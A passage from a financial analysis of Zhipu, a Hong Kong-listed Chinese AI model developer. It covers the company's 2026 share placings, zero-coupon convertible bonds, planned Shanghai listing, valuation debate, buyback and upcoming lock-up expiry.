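Issuing new shares dilutes existing owners, meaning each holds a smaller percentage of the company. A shareholder who owned 1% of Zhipu in June and bought no more shares owned about 0.91% after both placings.

The placing left existing shareholders with a smaller percentage of a company that has more cash, so they lose value only because the new shares were sold below the market price. On 11 September, Zhipu's 465.6 million shares were worth HK$369.2 billion, or HK$793 each. Adding the HK$15.7 billion from the placing gives HK$384.9 billion, or HK$789 for each of the new total of 487.6 million shares. The discount should therefore have lowered the share price by about half a percent.

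The actual fall was 9.1%, so investors must have been reacting mostly to something else. They may have been alarmed by how fast Zhipu was spending. In the September announcement, the company disclosed that it had spent all the money from its listing and nearly 35% of the July proceeds, and that spending had risen faster than expected. That 35% is almost HK$11 billion, spent in about two months.

At that pace, the money left from the July and September fundraisings would have lasted until about August 2027. Some of the early spending was probably advance payments for computers, so the pace may have slowed. Sales will also bring in cash.

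Zhipu plans to spend about 60% of the September money on developing models and on the computing to train and run them. Another 15% is for expansion, investments and possible acquisitions, and the remaining 25% is for working capital and strengthening the balance sheet.

### The convertible bonds

A convertible bond is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares at a price fixed in advance. The lender can convert at a profit if the shares rise above that price, or wait for repayment if they don't. In return for this choice, lenders accept a lower interest rate, and Zhipu's bonds pay no interest.

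Zhipu borrowed RMB20.14 billion through convertible bonds due in 2027, according to the summary of its filing in CNFOL's *智谱(02513)拟配售最多2196.5万股新H股及发行本金总额为201.4亿元的可换股债券* (2026). The bonds can be converted into shares at HK$892.50 each, about 12.6% above the last closing price. The amount owed is fixed in yuan but paid in dollars, so Zhipu will owe fewer dollars if the yuan falls against the dollar. Zhipu issued the bonds on 18 September and arranged for them to trade in Vienna, according to Yicai's *智谱：完成配售新H股及发行201.4亿元零息可换股债券* (2026).

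Each RMB1 million of bonds converts into about 1,309 shares. The table shows what those shares would be worth at different prices, using the exchange rate at the time of the sale.

| Share price (HK$) | Value of the shares (RMB) | Better choice for the holder |
|---|---|---|
| 319 | 356,000 | Repayment of RMB1 million |
| 892.50 | about 1 million | Little difference |
| 1,500 | 1.67 million | Conversion |

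At a share price of HK$319, a holder who converted would give up almost two thirds of the money owed. Unsurprisingly, the full RMB20.14 billion was still outstanding at the end of November. The shares would have to rise 180% before conversion made sense. They have risen much faster than that before, but Zhipu can't plan on them doing so again.

If the share price does not recover, Zhipu will have to repay about US$3 billion. That is about a third of what it raised from July to September, and more than 13 times its revenue in the year to June 2026. Yicai Global gives the due date as 16 September 2027. CNFOL's summary mentions no right for bondholders to demand earlier repayment, although many convertible bonds include one for events such as a takeover.

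To repay the bonds, Zhipu could set aside part of the money it has raised, borrow from banks or issue new bonds. It could also sell shares, but at HK$319 it would need to issue about 74 million, compared with the 26.4 million that conversion would create. A low share price therefore makes dilution through conversion less likely, but existing shareholders could be diluted much more if Zhipu had to sell shares to repay the bonds.

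The bonds were still a cheap way to borrow, since they gave Zhipu the use of US$3 billion for a year without interest when it urgently needed computing power. Whether they were a good deal depends on how much more the company can earn or raise before September 2027.

### The planned Shanghai listing

Zhipu also wants to sell mainland-traded shares, known as A shares, on Shanghai's STAR Market, where it had planned to list before it turned to Hong Kong. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Proposed Issue of A Shares and Listing on the Sci-Tech Board* (2026), published in June, sets out a plan to issue new shares equal to between 2% and 8% of the company's enlarged capital. The company wants to raise RMB15 billion, of which RMB12 billion would go to developing models, RMB2 billion to its cloud platform and RMB1 billion to working capital.

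The plan needed approval from shareholders, the Shanghai exchange and the national securities regulator, and Zhipu warned that it might not go ahead. By the end of November, the company had issued no A shares. Any shareholder approval lasts only 12 months, so Zhipu may have to seek it again if the process runs past mid-2027.

The lower share price has made the RMB15 billion target harder to reach. Zhipu has 487.6 million shares, so issuing 8% of the enlarged total would mean about 42 million new ones. At HK$319 each, they would raise about RMB11.5 billion. To raise RMB15 billion, Zhipu would need a price of about HK$415, or would have to use its option to sell up to 15% more shares and still get more than the Hong Kong price. A higher price is possible, because shares in companies listed in both Hong Kong and mainland China often cost more on the mainland.

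Even RMB15 billion would not cover the convertible bonds, and Zhipu has earmarked nearly all of it for other things.

### Is Zhipu worth HK$156 billion?

At HK$319 a share, Zhipu was worth about 89 times its revenue for the year to June 2026, which is a very high multiple for an ordinary company. Its market value was about 12 times the August ARR, and would be less than 7 times the US$3 billion that managers expect by the end of the year. At the June peak, it was more than 300 times ARR. The multiple fell because the share price dropped while sales rose.

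#### The optimists' case

Optimists can point to Zhipu's growth. In July the broker KGI (2026) put its annualised revenue at about US$1 billion, ten times its revenue for 2025. KGI also cited the first-quarter price rise and the 400% increase in usage as evidence of "material pricing power", though a shortage of computing capacity could explain both.

Zhipu also attracted investors because, when it listed, almost no other publicly traded company was devoted mainly to large language models. Such scarcity can push a share price far above what a company's sales would justify, but the effect can fade quickly.

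The most ambitious part of the case is the comparison with Anthropic. KGI noted that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had reached US$2.5 billion in annual revenue within nine months and taken more than half of the AI coding market. Zhipu sells a similar product at a much lower price. Anthropic's shares began trading in November at a valuation of nearly US$1.5 trillion, National Business Daily reported, about 75 times Zhipu's value a few days later. If Zhipu could build even a small version of the same business, its value could rise a lot.

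Anthropic is a poor guide to Zhipu's profits. KGI considered Anthropic the financially strongest of the four developers it compared, and Anthropic's managers expected to return to profit soon. Zhipu has set no date for reaching profit. KGI also understated Zhipu's 2025 net loss, giving it as about US$0.47 billion, which is close to the adjusted loss. The net loss was nearer US$0.7 billion.

#### The sceptics' case

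In June, Dina doubted whether "a deeply unprofitable lab" could turn a stock-market boom into a lasting business. Five months later, after the share price had fallen 89%, Zhang Beibei's *GLM-5.4 之后，智谱离赚钱近了吗？* (2026) gave three reasons for the decline: Zhipu was no longer a rarity because more model developers were listing, its revenue growth had not improved its margins, and a large block of shares would soon become available for sale.

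Zhipu's thin margin weakens the argument that growth justifies its market value. If annual sales reached US$3 billion at the first-half gross margin of 26.4%, Zhipu would have a gross profit of about US$0.8 billion to cover research and all other expenses. Its market value in late November was 25 times that gross profit.

Zhang expects no lasting recovery until the margin stops falling and the loss grows more slowly than revenue. Zhipu has already met the second condition, as its adjusted loss rose 12% in the first half of 2026 while revenue rose 400%. But the margin is the better measure, and it was still falling. Zhang also doubts that GLM-5.4 will help, because its repeated layers make every answer cost more.

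The sceptics better explain why the price fell. But the shares were not necessarily still overpriced at HK$319, because much of the bad news was public by then and the year-end sales figure had yet to be published.

### The buyback and the January release of shares

On 10 November Zhipu announced that it would buy back up to HK$4 billion of its shares, according to Zhang. Unlike issuing new shares, a buyback uses the company's cash and leaves the remaining shareholders with a larger percentage of the company. At HK$319 a share, the full amount would buy about 12.5 million shares, or 2.6% of the total.

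Zhipu had sold shares at HK$714 two months earlier, so buying them back at less than half that price would benefit the shareholders who don't sell. But HK$4 billion is about a sixth of what Zhipu may owe its bondholders in 2027, and the company raised money in September because it was spending faster than planned. The HK$4 billion was a maximum, and Zhipu did not have to spend all of it. Its share count did not change in November, and it held no repurchased shares at the end of the month, so it had probably bought few or none.

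Some of the shareholders who invested before the listing are under a lock-up, which bars them from selling until 8 January 2027, a year after the listing. Zhang puts the shares involved at nearly 40% of the total, or about 190 million shares, worth roughly HK$60 billion at the November price. The buyback could absorb only about one in fifteen of these shares.

Many of these investors paid far less than HK$319, so they could still sell at a large profit. They may choose not to, and some may be unable to sell immediately because unlisted shares cannot trade in Hong Kong until Zhipu converts them into H shares, which requires regulatory approval. The price may have fallen partly because other investors expected the release.

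The previous lock-up ended on 8 July and covered about 26 million shares held by the cornerstone investors. The price rose the next day, but that is an imperfect guide to January, when the release will be about seven times as large and will follow a long fall in the price. Heavy selling by the early investors would take no cash from Zhipu, but it could lower the price Zhipu gets for its next share sale, just as the company prepares to repay the bonds.
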